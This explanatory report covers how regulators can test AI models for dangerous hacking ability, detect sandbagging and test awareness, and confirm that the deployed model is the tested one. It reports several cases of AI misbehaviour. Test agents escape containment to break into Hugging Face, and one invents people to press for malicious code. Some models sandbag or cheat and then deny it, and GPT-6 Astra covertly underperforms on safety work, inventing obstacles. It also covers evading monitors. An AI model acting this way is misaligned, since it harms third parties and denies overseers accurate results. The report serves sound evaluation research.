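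But extra effort doesn't turn every failure into a success. The retrained gpt-oss still could not complete the simulated networks on its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before its tokens ran out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much computing when it answers to make up for the smaller training run. By the same estimate, models with more training score higher at any given computing budget for answering.

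Evaluators can resolve most of the remaining difficulty by putting in as much effort as a plausible misuser could. If a criminal could teach the model an ability, the regulator should count it, even if the model lacked it before. If the teaching would take a laboratory of experts, the regulator can leave the ability out when the concern is petty crime, but not when it is a hostile state. Evaluators should also keep the final test tasks out of the training set, as OpenAI did with the professional-level puzzles, so that a success shows skill rather than memory.

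### Keeping the test contained

Elicitation makes a test more dangerous because the evaluator removes the safeguards, supplies hacking tools and lets the model keep trying for a long time. In July 2026, agents in such tests at OpenAI and AISI acted against real targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

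OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of 898 very difficult hacking tasks, which several models attempted with reduced safeguards. The test computers had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal server. Agents that were supposed to work separately found flaws in that server, used it to leave one another messages, and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

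The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents mainly responsible had also used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability creates similar conditions, because it needs hard tasks and large budgets. OpenAI staff also missed chances to intervene. They had seen an agent using the improvised message board in May, and when a security alert led responders to it in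 June, the responders decided the test could continue.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so its incident did not involve an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on alert people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution.

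Both organisations have changed how they run tests. OpenAI is isolating its test computers more strictly, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring the models' written reasoning. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that the model can solve each task by the intended route. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices concluded that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

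Containment makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and search for advice. The evaluator can make up for much of this by installing tools and reference material before the test begins. It should assume the agents will attack any remaining connection, as they did with OpenAI's software server. It should also tell the model which systems are off limits, let the model report that it is stuck, and give someone the authority to stop the test at the first sign of unexpected traffic. An evaluator that cannot safely contain an attempt of 100 million tokens should run a smaller one and state the smaller budget as a limit on its finding.

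## Detecting models that underperform or recognise the test

Even with good tools and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, a model will score low on a test if it deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. Better prompts and larger budgets usually fix ordinary under-elicitation, but they may have no effect on sandbagging. If a model fails the intrusion exercise 59 times, the regulator has to consider three explanations besides inability.

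| Explanation | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds back of its own accord | Training has made it wary of anything that looks harmful, so it quietly does less | Further training; running the same task under a different description |
| The developer arranges it | The company trains the model to fail tasks that resemble a known test | New or unannounced tests; further training; internal records |
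| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | It notices that the company network is fake and stops taking the task seriously | More realistic tests; comparison with ordinary use |

A model can both recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it. To fail tests but work normally for customers, a model needs some way to tell the two apart, so recognition often makes deliberate underperformance possible. But recognition doesn't lower a score by itself, since a model that recognises a test may perform just as well.

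### The Volkswagen precedent

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary American roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

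Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models, the company admitted that its software recognised official tests. The software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and switched the emissions controls fully on only during a test.

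The laboratory equipment had worked properly, and repeating the test there would have produced another pass. The researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring the same gases where it could not recognise a test, and they didn't need the company's permission. An AI evaluator can partly copy this method by buying ordinary customer accounts under another name and running some of its tasks through them. Filters on the public product limit this to milder tasks. But if the anonymous accounts get much better results on those tasks than the evaluator's known account does, the developer should be asked to explain the difference.

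The comparison with cars is limited because ordinary use reveals little about a model's ability to, for example, break into a network. Every drive produces exhaust, but very few customers ask a model to do this. Investigators could also find the test-recognising routine in Volkswagen's software, whereas a model's weights contain no such routine that anyone could read.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

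Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when prompted to underperform selectively, did worse on questions about dangerous knowledge but kept their scores on general questions. The researchers also trained models to hide specific knowledge unless the prompt contained a password.

Such "password-locked" models are useful because researchers can prove that the ability is there by entering the password and seeing the score rise. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues used them in 2024 to test whether further training would restore the ability without the password. A few high-quality worked examples were often enough to restore it completely. Training on one hidden skill could also unlock others, even some behind a different password. When the researchers could only score the model's attempts, rewarding the good ones often worked too.

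Training was less reliable when the examples were poor. This matters most for very capable models, because the people writing the examples may be worse at the task than the model.

### The 2025 detection exercise

The UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic used password-locked models to test how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. In that study, Taylor and colleagues gave three or four people 160 person-hours to judge five models without training them, and another 80 hours with training allowed. The evaluators knew neither the passwords nor how many of the models were sandbagging, but they could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was honest. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses.

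| Model | What it really was | Verdict before training | Verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | Honest | Sandbagging |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking puzzles | Sandbagging | Not sandbagging |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | Sandbagging | Not sandbagging |
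| Yew | An honest weak model, padded to look larger | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |

Taken at face value, the verdicts before training were so poor that an accusation was evidence that a model was honest. But five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. Catching one sandbagger out of two is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The rules also rewarded confident accusations, which probably made the verdicts more extreme.

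Yew was a copy of the weak comparison model, with added layers that did nothing. The evaluators expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they became suspicious when it made ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had just failed. A regulator who expects a new model to be capable could make the same error.

Lack of time explains some of the failures. The evaluators never trained any model on the hacking puzzles and never trained Yew at all. When the researchers later trained Oak on the puzzles, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. In an easier trial round, where the honest models had no odd habits, the evaluators caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest model.

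Taylor and colleagues think their setup best represents a dishonest developer, because they trained the underperformance directly into the models. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might leave more evidence in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the evaluator's methods and be harder to catch.

### How the detection methods work

| Method | Access it needs | Result in the 2025 exercise |
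|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Black-box | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Probing activations | The model's activations | Correct for Cedar, useless for Oak, false alarms for Baobab |
| Adding noise to the weights | Ability to alter the model | Slightly larger gains where a model was sandbagging |
| Further training on the test task | Fine-tuning | Restored both sandbaggers, and improved some honest models |
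| Further training on other tasks | Fine-tuning | Helped with Cedar but not with Oak |

In **further training**, the evaluator trains the suspect model many times on a single record of a person or a stronger model completing one of the tasks, then runs the test again. A model can learn only a little from one example, so a large rise in its score suggests that it already had the ability. Cedar's gains roughly matched how much it had been holding back on each test.

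Further training can also improve honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying one game. Training can also make a model seem to have hidden more than it did. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, while training raised it by about 35. Further training is therefore better for showing what a model can do than for proving that it was sandbagging.

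The training examples have to resemble the test. Training Oak on reasoning or programming tasks did not raise its hacking score, and training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not restore either sandbagging model's performance. To check the intrusion claim, the evaluator therefore needs worked examples of break-ins on similar simulated networks. If nobody can produce one, the evaluator can reward the model's own successful attempts, but this fails if the model never succeeds. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well whenever it detects training and keep holding back elsewhere.

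**Added noise** relies on the idea that holding back needs some extra mechanism in the model, which a random disturbance might break before it damages the ability itself. The evaluator adds small random numbers to the weights, repeats the test at several noise levels and calculates

ξ = (highest score with noise) / (score without noise).

An honest model should usually get worse, giving a ξ of about 1 or less. In the exercise, ξ averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. A model that starts at 50% would then score 54.5% or 52%, and individual results varied by more than that difference. Choosing the highest of many scores also raises ξ by chance. The method had looked much better on models that were only following an instruction to underperform, whose scores roughly doubled. It needs so many runs that it would be very expensive on a task like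 the intrusion exercise.

**Probes** check a model's activations for signs of deception. The evaluators trained theirs by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe correctly gave high deception scores on many of the tests, but the evaluators didn't trust it enough to change their verdict. Baobab's double negatives also triggered high scores.

The evaluators' one good check on a probe was to tell a model openly to underperform and see whether the probe's score rose. The score from Oak's probe didn't rise, so they discarded that probe instead of treating its low scores as reassuring. Probes may also be weaker on hacking tasks, since a model can fail to break into a network without stating anything false.

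### Reading the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator can read this text or have another model monitor it. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the o3 model was shown documents suggesting that a high score on a chemistry test would stop its release. It wrote that it should fail some questions on purpose, and answered only four out of ten correctly. OpenAI calls this a covert action, meaning that a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, the UK institute's position at the end of 2025 was that models could deliberately underperform when prompted, but nobody had evidence that they did so spontaneously.

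A model that writes down its plan is easy to catch, but written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put hints in test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Asking models afterwards is also unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK institute ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five cheated. When asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, and their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. An evaluator who relies on reasoning and confessions could miss either cheating, which raises a score, or sandbagging, which lowers it.

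Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, researchers asked 13 models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported that the models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a 60.9% success rate for Astra on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could evade monitors built to detect it.

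The institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. It measured, among other things, what models can do without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a good competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less an evaluator can infer from the absence of a written plan to fail.

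Models are still limited in what they can hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text, and the institute found that models struggle to control reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Choosing a wrong answer in a question set takes almost no reasoning, but failing convincingly throughout a 15-hour intrusion exercise probably takes much more, so written reasoning should be more informative in the exercise.

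Evidence is mixed on whether seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch violations. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions missed almost nothing when OpenAI tuned it to flag anything doubtful. But in a British simulation where GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra, the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not explain the result or give the number of cases. A plausible justification may have made the violations look acceptable.

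For confidentiality reasons, OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from the same family may also share blind spots. An access agreement should therefore let the evaluator run a monitor from another developer, perhaps on isolated machines.

### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

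In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that one of its models, Astra, had underperformed without being told to. In August its researchers had noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to measure sabotage by models made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, reports what happened to the gap when OpenAI excluded some attempts.

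| Attempts excluded | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where the reasoning expresses even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Searching the reasoning for an explicit decision to hold back would therefore have explained only 0.3 points of the 5-point gap that remained after accounting for open refusals. Searching for ethical doubt explains most of the gap, but would flag much honest work. In OpenAI's internal use, 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety tasks and 2.9% of its reasoning on capabilities tasks contained such doubt. Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests.

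OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, offers the simpler explanation that the model treats the tasks as "sketchy" but avoids refusing openly. This fits the finding that an extra instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%. The gap also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI found that one automatic grader scored covert underperformance above both refusal and full effort in some tests, though it couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

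A model that underperforms for an innocent reason still gets an inaccurate score. A hacking exercise looks at least as objectionable as safety research, and the training that produces a helpful-only model may remove only its open refusals. Taylor and colleagues had already listed training against refusals as a way developers could accidentally produce hidden underperformance. A model able to complete the intrusion exercise in 7% of attempts would succeed in only 4.4%, below the 5% pass mark, if it lost the same proportion of its successes as Astra lost of its graded items.

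OpenAI's paired design is useful to outside evaluators because it needs only black-box access. They can describe the same simulated network once as a criminal's target and once as a client's system in an authorised security check. But the comparison needs many runs, so short tasks suit it better than the full exercise. If each attempt either passes or fails, an evaluator needs about 490 attempts under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 10% and 16%.

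### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about tests or graders. The results depend heavily on the setting.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentions a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | One of the UK institute's tests before release | 96% |
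| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Apollo Research's tests for deception | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work based on real conversations | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| Six models in an OpenAI study | One particular test | 57% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | Real coding work | 4.6% to 23.5% |

These are minimum figures, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, as Anthropic found when it examined the activations of Mythos Preview. They also include false alarms, since OpenAI's six models sometimes suspected a test during real work. A model that mentions a possible test in nearly every run may not be able to tell tests from real work.

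Tests of propensity suffer most when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days. For a capability test, the evaluator needs to know whether suspicion changes the score, and can start by comparing the success rate in runs where the model mentioned a test with the rate in runs where it did not. A difference would suggest that suspicion matters but not prove it, since models may suspect a test because a task is unusually hard or looks impossible. OpenAI found that much of Astra's speculation in one hacking test was about whether the task was deliberately unsolvable.

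Testing a model on realistic tasks is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' real coding conversations, kept everything up to the last step, and had Astra continue from there with simulated tools. When a second model tried to tell the simulated continuation from the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, the reasoning suggested awareness of being tested in 9.6% of Astra's continuations, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, although other models had produced many of those originals.

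No company can supply thousands of real criminal break-ins for this purpose, so the intrusion exercise will always be somewhat artificial. The evaluator can reduce the effect of this by running the exercise under several descriptions. In one of them, the evaluator should openly tell the model that it is an authorised test and ask for full effort. When the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, its best result under any description is what counts.

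### What a regulator may conclude from a clean result

"We found no sign of sandbagging" can mean that one person read some transcripts, or that the evaluator tried to restore a hidden ability and couldn't. The evaluators in the 2025 exercise read Cedar's transcripts at length and judged it the only model fit for release.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model which failed the exercise is hiding the ability. A search for signs of sandbagging that would catch half of all sandbaggers, and never accuses an honest model, lowers the chance to

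(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

If the evaluator instead fine-tunes the model with a method that would restore a hidden ability 95% of the time, and the model still fails, the chance that it is hiding the ability falls to about 0.6%. Both detection rates are invented, but the evaluator can get some idea of the real ones by testing its methods on a model known to be sandbagging. To make one, it would train a copy of the model to hide an ability unless given a password. Because the model may not have the ability in question, the evaluator would use a lesser one that the model has shown, such as breaking into a small network. A colleague who doesn't know the password then tries to find and restore the hidden ability. If the method fails on this copy, finding nothing with it in the real model is very weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Success is encouraging but not conclusive, since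 an ability hidden in the real model may be harder to restore.

For the intrusion claim, a regulator could accept a statement that the model failed 59 attempts, that it failed again after training on worked examples of break-ins to similar networks, and that the same training restored a hidden ability in a locked copy. It should not accept the broader statement that the model does not deliberately underperform, because no current method can establish that.

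If the evaluator finds sandbagging, the low score no longer supports the developer's claim, but the model is not necessarily dangerous. The evaluator still has to restore the ability and measure it. The finding also does not show who was responsible, because a model that a company trained to fail and one that learned to fail by accident can behave identically in every test. To tell them apart, the regulator needs to see the developer's training records and talk to the people who kept them.

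## Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Suppose the model has failed the intrusion exercise 59 times and failed again after training on worked examples. The regulator has good evidence about one set of weights, running with certain tools on certain days. But the developer's claim is about the model in use, which may not be the one that was tested.

| How the two come to differ | Example |
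|---|---|
| The developer submits a special version | Meta's entry on a public leaderboard in 2025 |
| The developer updates the model after the test | ChatGPT's default model in autumn 2025 |
| The service sends requests to several models | Claude Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to a weaker model |
| Staff use a stronger model than customers do | Research versions that the company has not released |

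The tested model can differ from the one in use even when the developer acts in good faith. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October, and reports that the update cut unsatisfactory answers to users in distress by 65 to 80%. A September test of those conversations would have been out of date within weeks.

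In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured such changes over a longer period by having models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had disappeared a year later and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth, GPT-4.1, kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Facchini measured bias, not ability, and could not establish why the pattern changed.

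A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights, when a developer alters the hidden instructions, filters, tools, memory or routing around it. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A new filter doesn't affect the intrusion claim, because the evaluator tests that claim with safeguards off, but a new tool could affect it greatly.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

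Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), gave one, Maverick, a score of 1417 on LMArena, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick had quickly taken second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

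LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

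Meta said it had been experimenting with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry's full name included the word "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the result was for a different version from the one they could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have been clearer, and it tightened its rules.

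The votes measured which answers people liked, so the drop of 30 places is weak evidence of any difference in ability. But it does show how much a result can depend on which version the developer submits. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would instead gain by submitting a version that scores lower than the one it sells.

### Fingerprinting the weights

An evaluator that tests a model before release may receive a copy that isn't final. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5* system card that it gave CAISI and the UK institute a "representative launch checkpoint" and another with reduced refusals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. "Representative" suggests a close match to the released model, but outsiders can't tell how close.

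A hash can settle whether two copies are identical. It is a short fingerprint of a file, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The check has four steps:

1. Before the test, the developer calculates the hash of the weights and sends it to the regulator. This commits the developer to one file without revealing anything useful about its contents.
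2. At the start of the test, the evaluator calculates the hash of the file it is about to test and compares it with the first one.
3. After release, an inspector calculates the hash of the file on the developer's servers.
4. If all three hashes match, the weights are the same. If one differs, the developer has to explain what changed.

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the developer can't substitute another file later unnoticed. The comparison at the start of the test is as important as the one after release, because a developer could commit to its real model and then hand over a weaker one for testing.

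Exact matching causes two practical problems. First, developers often save money by serving a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely. Compression changes the hash but usually has little effect on ability. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowered a large Llama 3 model's score on a general knowledge exam from 78.2% to 77.8%. The developer should therefore commit to the hash of every copy it plans to use. Second, the evaluator ran the intrusion exercise on a helpful-only version, whose weights differ from those of the version on sale. The developer should commit to the hashes of both versions and keep the training records that connect them, and the evaluator should check that they perform similarly on harmless tasks.

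The settings need a fingerprint too. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that the same weights can behave differently depending on the provider, region, product tier or date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a record that links the approved version to a particular deployment, including its prompts, tools and safeguards, and names who can change them. The developer can hash this record, but should first add a long random number to it and reveal that number only to the inspector. Otherwise, a rival might guess short settings and check the guess against the hash.

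Matching hashes show that the developer has the right file, but not that this file produces the answers customers receive. The developer could show the inspector one machine with the tested weights while other machines run something else. Checking servers at random would help. If a tenth of them ran another model, an inspector who checked 30 would miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). But this requires a complete list of servers and confidence that nobody has tampered with the software that reports the hash. Without such trusted access, the regulator has to take the developer's word or rely on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running.

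### Comparing outputs through the public interface

An evaluator without access to the servers can save the model's answers during the test and compare them with answers from the public service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The evaluator sends the same prompts to both models several times, because a model's answers vary, and calculates

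D = S(test, test) + S(public, public) − 2 × S(test, public).

S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the same model wrote all the answers, those from the test resemble the public ones as much as they resemble each other, so D is close to zero. To decide when D is suspiciously large, the evaluator mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates D for each split. If the real D exceeds 95% of these values, the evaluator reports a difference. This limits false alarms to about 5%. A test's power is the share of real differences it catches.

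Gao and colleagues' test, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, had a median power of 77.4% against compressed copies and copies that add a hidden watermark to their text. It detected every complete swap of one model for another, except between Llama models, where its power was about 75%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

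A company can defeat this test by replacing only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed copy of the model, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

| Method | How well it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Often reveals the model family, but not its size or whether it is compressed | A hidden instruction to claim another name |
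| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | About 98% accurate between different models in earlier work, but about 50% (guessing) for compressed copies | Compression |
| Compare scores on standard tests | Can reveal a much weaker model | Sending known test questions to the genuine model |
| Compare token probabilities | Can reveal even a compressed copy | Withholding the probabilities, or giving genuine ones only to suspected auditors |

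Missing a compressed copy matters little for a capability claim, because the copy's abilities are nearly the same as the original model's. A more serious problem is that a provider can hide any kind of substitute by routing the test questions it recognizes to the genuine model. The evaluator should therefore write new prompts that resemble ordinary use and send them from anonymous accounts.

Newer tests are better at catching partial substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each public answer with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how improbable each public answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate changes in settings tend to make all the answers more or less probable together, so API-TAIL corrects for that shift and counts the answers that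 are still very improbable.

*API-TAIL*'s developers simulated services that replaced 10% of answers with those of another model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the cases where the developers compared all three tests, the two older ones, calibrated to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, caught no substitutions. But *API-TAIL* never caught one substitute, an earlier release of the same model, when the model developer's own platform served it with default settings. On real services that appeared honest, its false alarm rate was as high as 6.9%. A regulator that tested the service with that rate every week would expect three or four false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to an inquiry before any penalty.

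*API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the advertised model, which an outside evaluator of a closed model doesn't have. The evaluator can still use Gao and colleagues' test, which needs only saved answers but is weak at detecting partial substitution. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such comparisons from checks that use a shared random seed, which let someone with the weights recompute individual outputs.

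Saved answers are useful only if they come from the launch version with its normal settings. Comparing a helpful-only version with the public product would show that the first lacks refusals, not whether the developer had substituted a different model. The evaluator should also buy access directly from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, whose services had been used in 187 academic papers. Of the 24 model services checked, 11 failed an identity test. One Google model scored about 84% on medical questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour does not by itself identify the cause, and that a service that passes a check once may later change.

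### When only some requests go to another model

A comparison of test scores shows why partial substitution is so hard to detect. Suppose the tested model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and another model answers 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false alarm rate, the evaluator needs this many answers from each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

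Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the desired power. With rates of 0.80 and 0.76, n is about 1,700 questions per side. With only 1,000 per side, the test would detect the difference only about 58% of the time.

If the weaker model answers only a fifth of the requests, the service's average is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 76% = 79.2%. The gap shrinks to 0.8 points, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the evaluator needs almost 24 times as many questions.

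| Share of requests the other model answers | Gap in average score | Questions needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 points | 1,700 |
| Half | 2 points | 6,500 |
| A fifth | 0.8 points | 40,000 |
| A tenth | 0.4 points | 158,000 |

Asking both sides the same questions lowers these numbers somewhat. *API-TAIL* needs far fewer requests because it uses the full text of each answer and looks for individual answers that don't fit, whereas a score records only whether each answer was right.

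An average can also hide the most serious risk. Suppose a service randomly assigns a fifth of its conversations to a stronger model that can break into networks. A criminal who starts ten conversations has an 89% chance of reaching that model. A regulator should therefore ask the developer to list every model the service can use, and apply the claim about network intrusion to the most capable one.

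### Models outside the test

Even a complete list for one service can leave out the developer's other models, which may include research models, preview versions for business partners, versions trained for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers only the most visible or best-behaved system.

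Several models can share a product name. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card covers a main model, a "thinking" model, smaller versions of both and a "pro" setting that uses more computing power, but it concentrates on the first two. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI skipped a set of professional-level hacking puzzles for the Pro version because the standard version had already "saturated" the test. Skipping them was reasonable, but the puzzles couldn't show how much more Pro might achieve on harder tasks.

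Access can also depend on the evaluator's country. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator outside the US might therefore be able to test only Fable 5.1, the filtered version of the same model.

A model a developer uses only internally is harder to check, because outsiders may not know it exists and have no public answers to compare. It can still cause harm if someone steals its weights or if it escapes its restrictions, as the agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's test computers. Brundage and colleagues propose tracking a company's use of computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run. They also want protected channels for employees to report one. METR's assessments of unreleased models depend on internal information from the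 companies.

The regulator can start by requiring developers to list all their models above a certain capability level, including those that only staff use. A developer that says its public model cannot complete the intrusion exercise should also disclose whether any of its other models can.

### When to test again, and who reports the change

A result should remain valid only while the conditions behind it hold. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to specify the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should require a new test. For the intrusion claim, these rules would be a reasonable start:

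| Change | What to test | Who should report it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Repeat the intrusion exercise | Developer |
| A compressed copy of the tested weights | Compare scores on short hacking tasks | Developer or hosting company |
| New tools, teams of agents or larger token limits | Repeat the exercise with the additions | Whoever adds them |
| Customers can now fine-tune the model | Repeat the exercise after fine-tuning | Developer |
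| Weaker filters | Test the safeguards again; the capability result still holds | Developer |
| Requests go to an untested model | Test that model | Whoever controls the routing |
| Staff begin using a more capable model | Test it before wide internal use | Developer |

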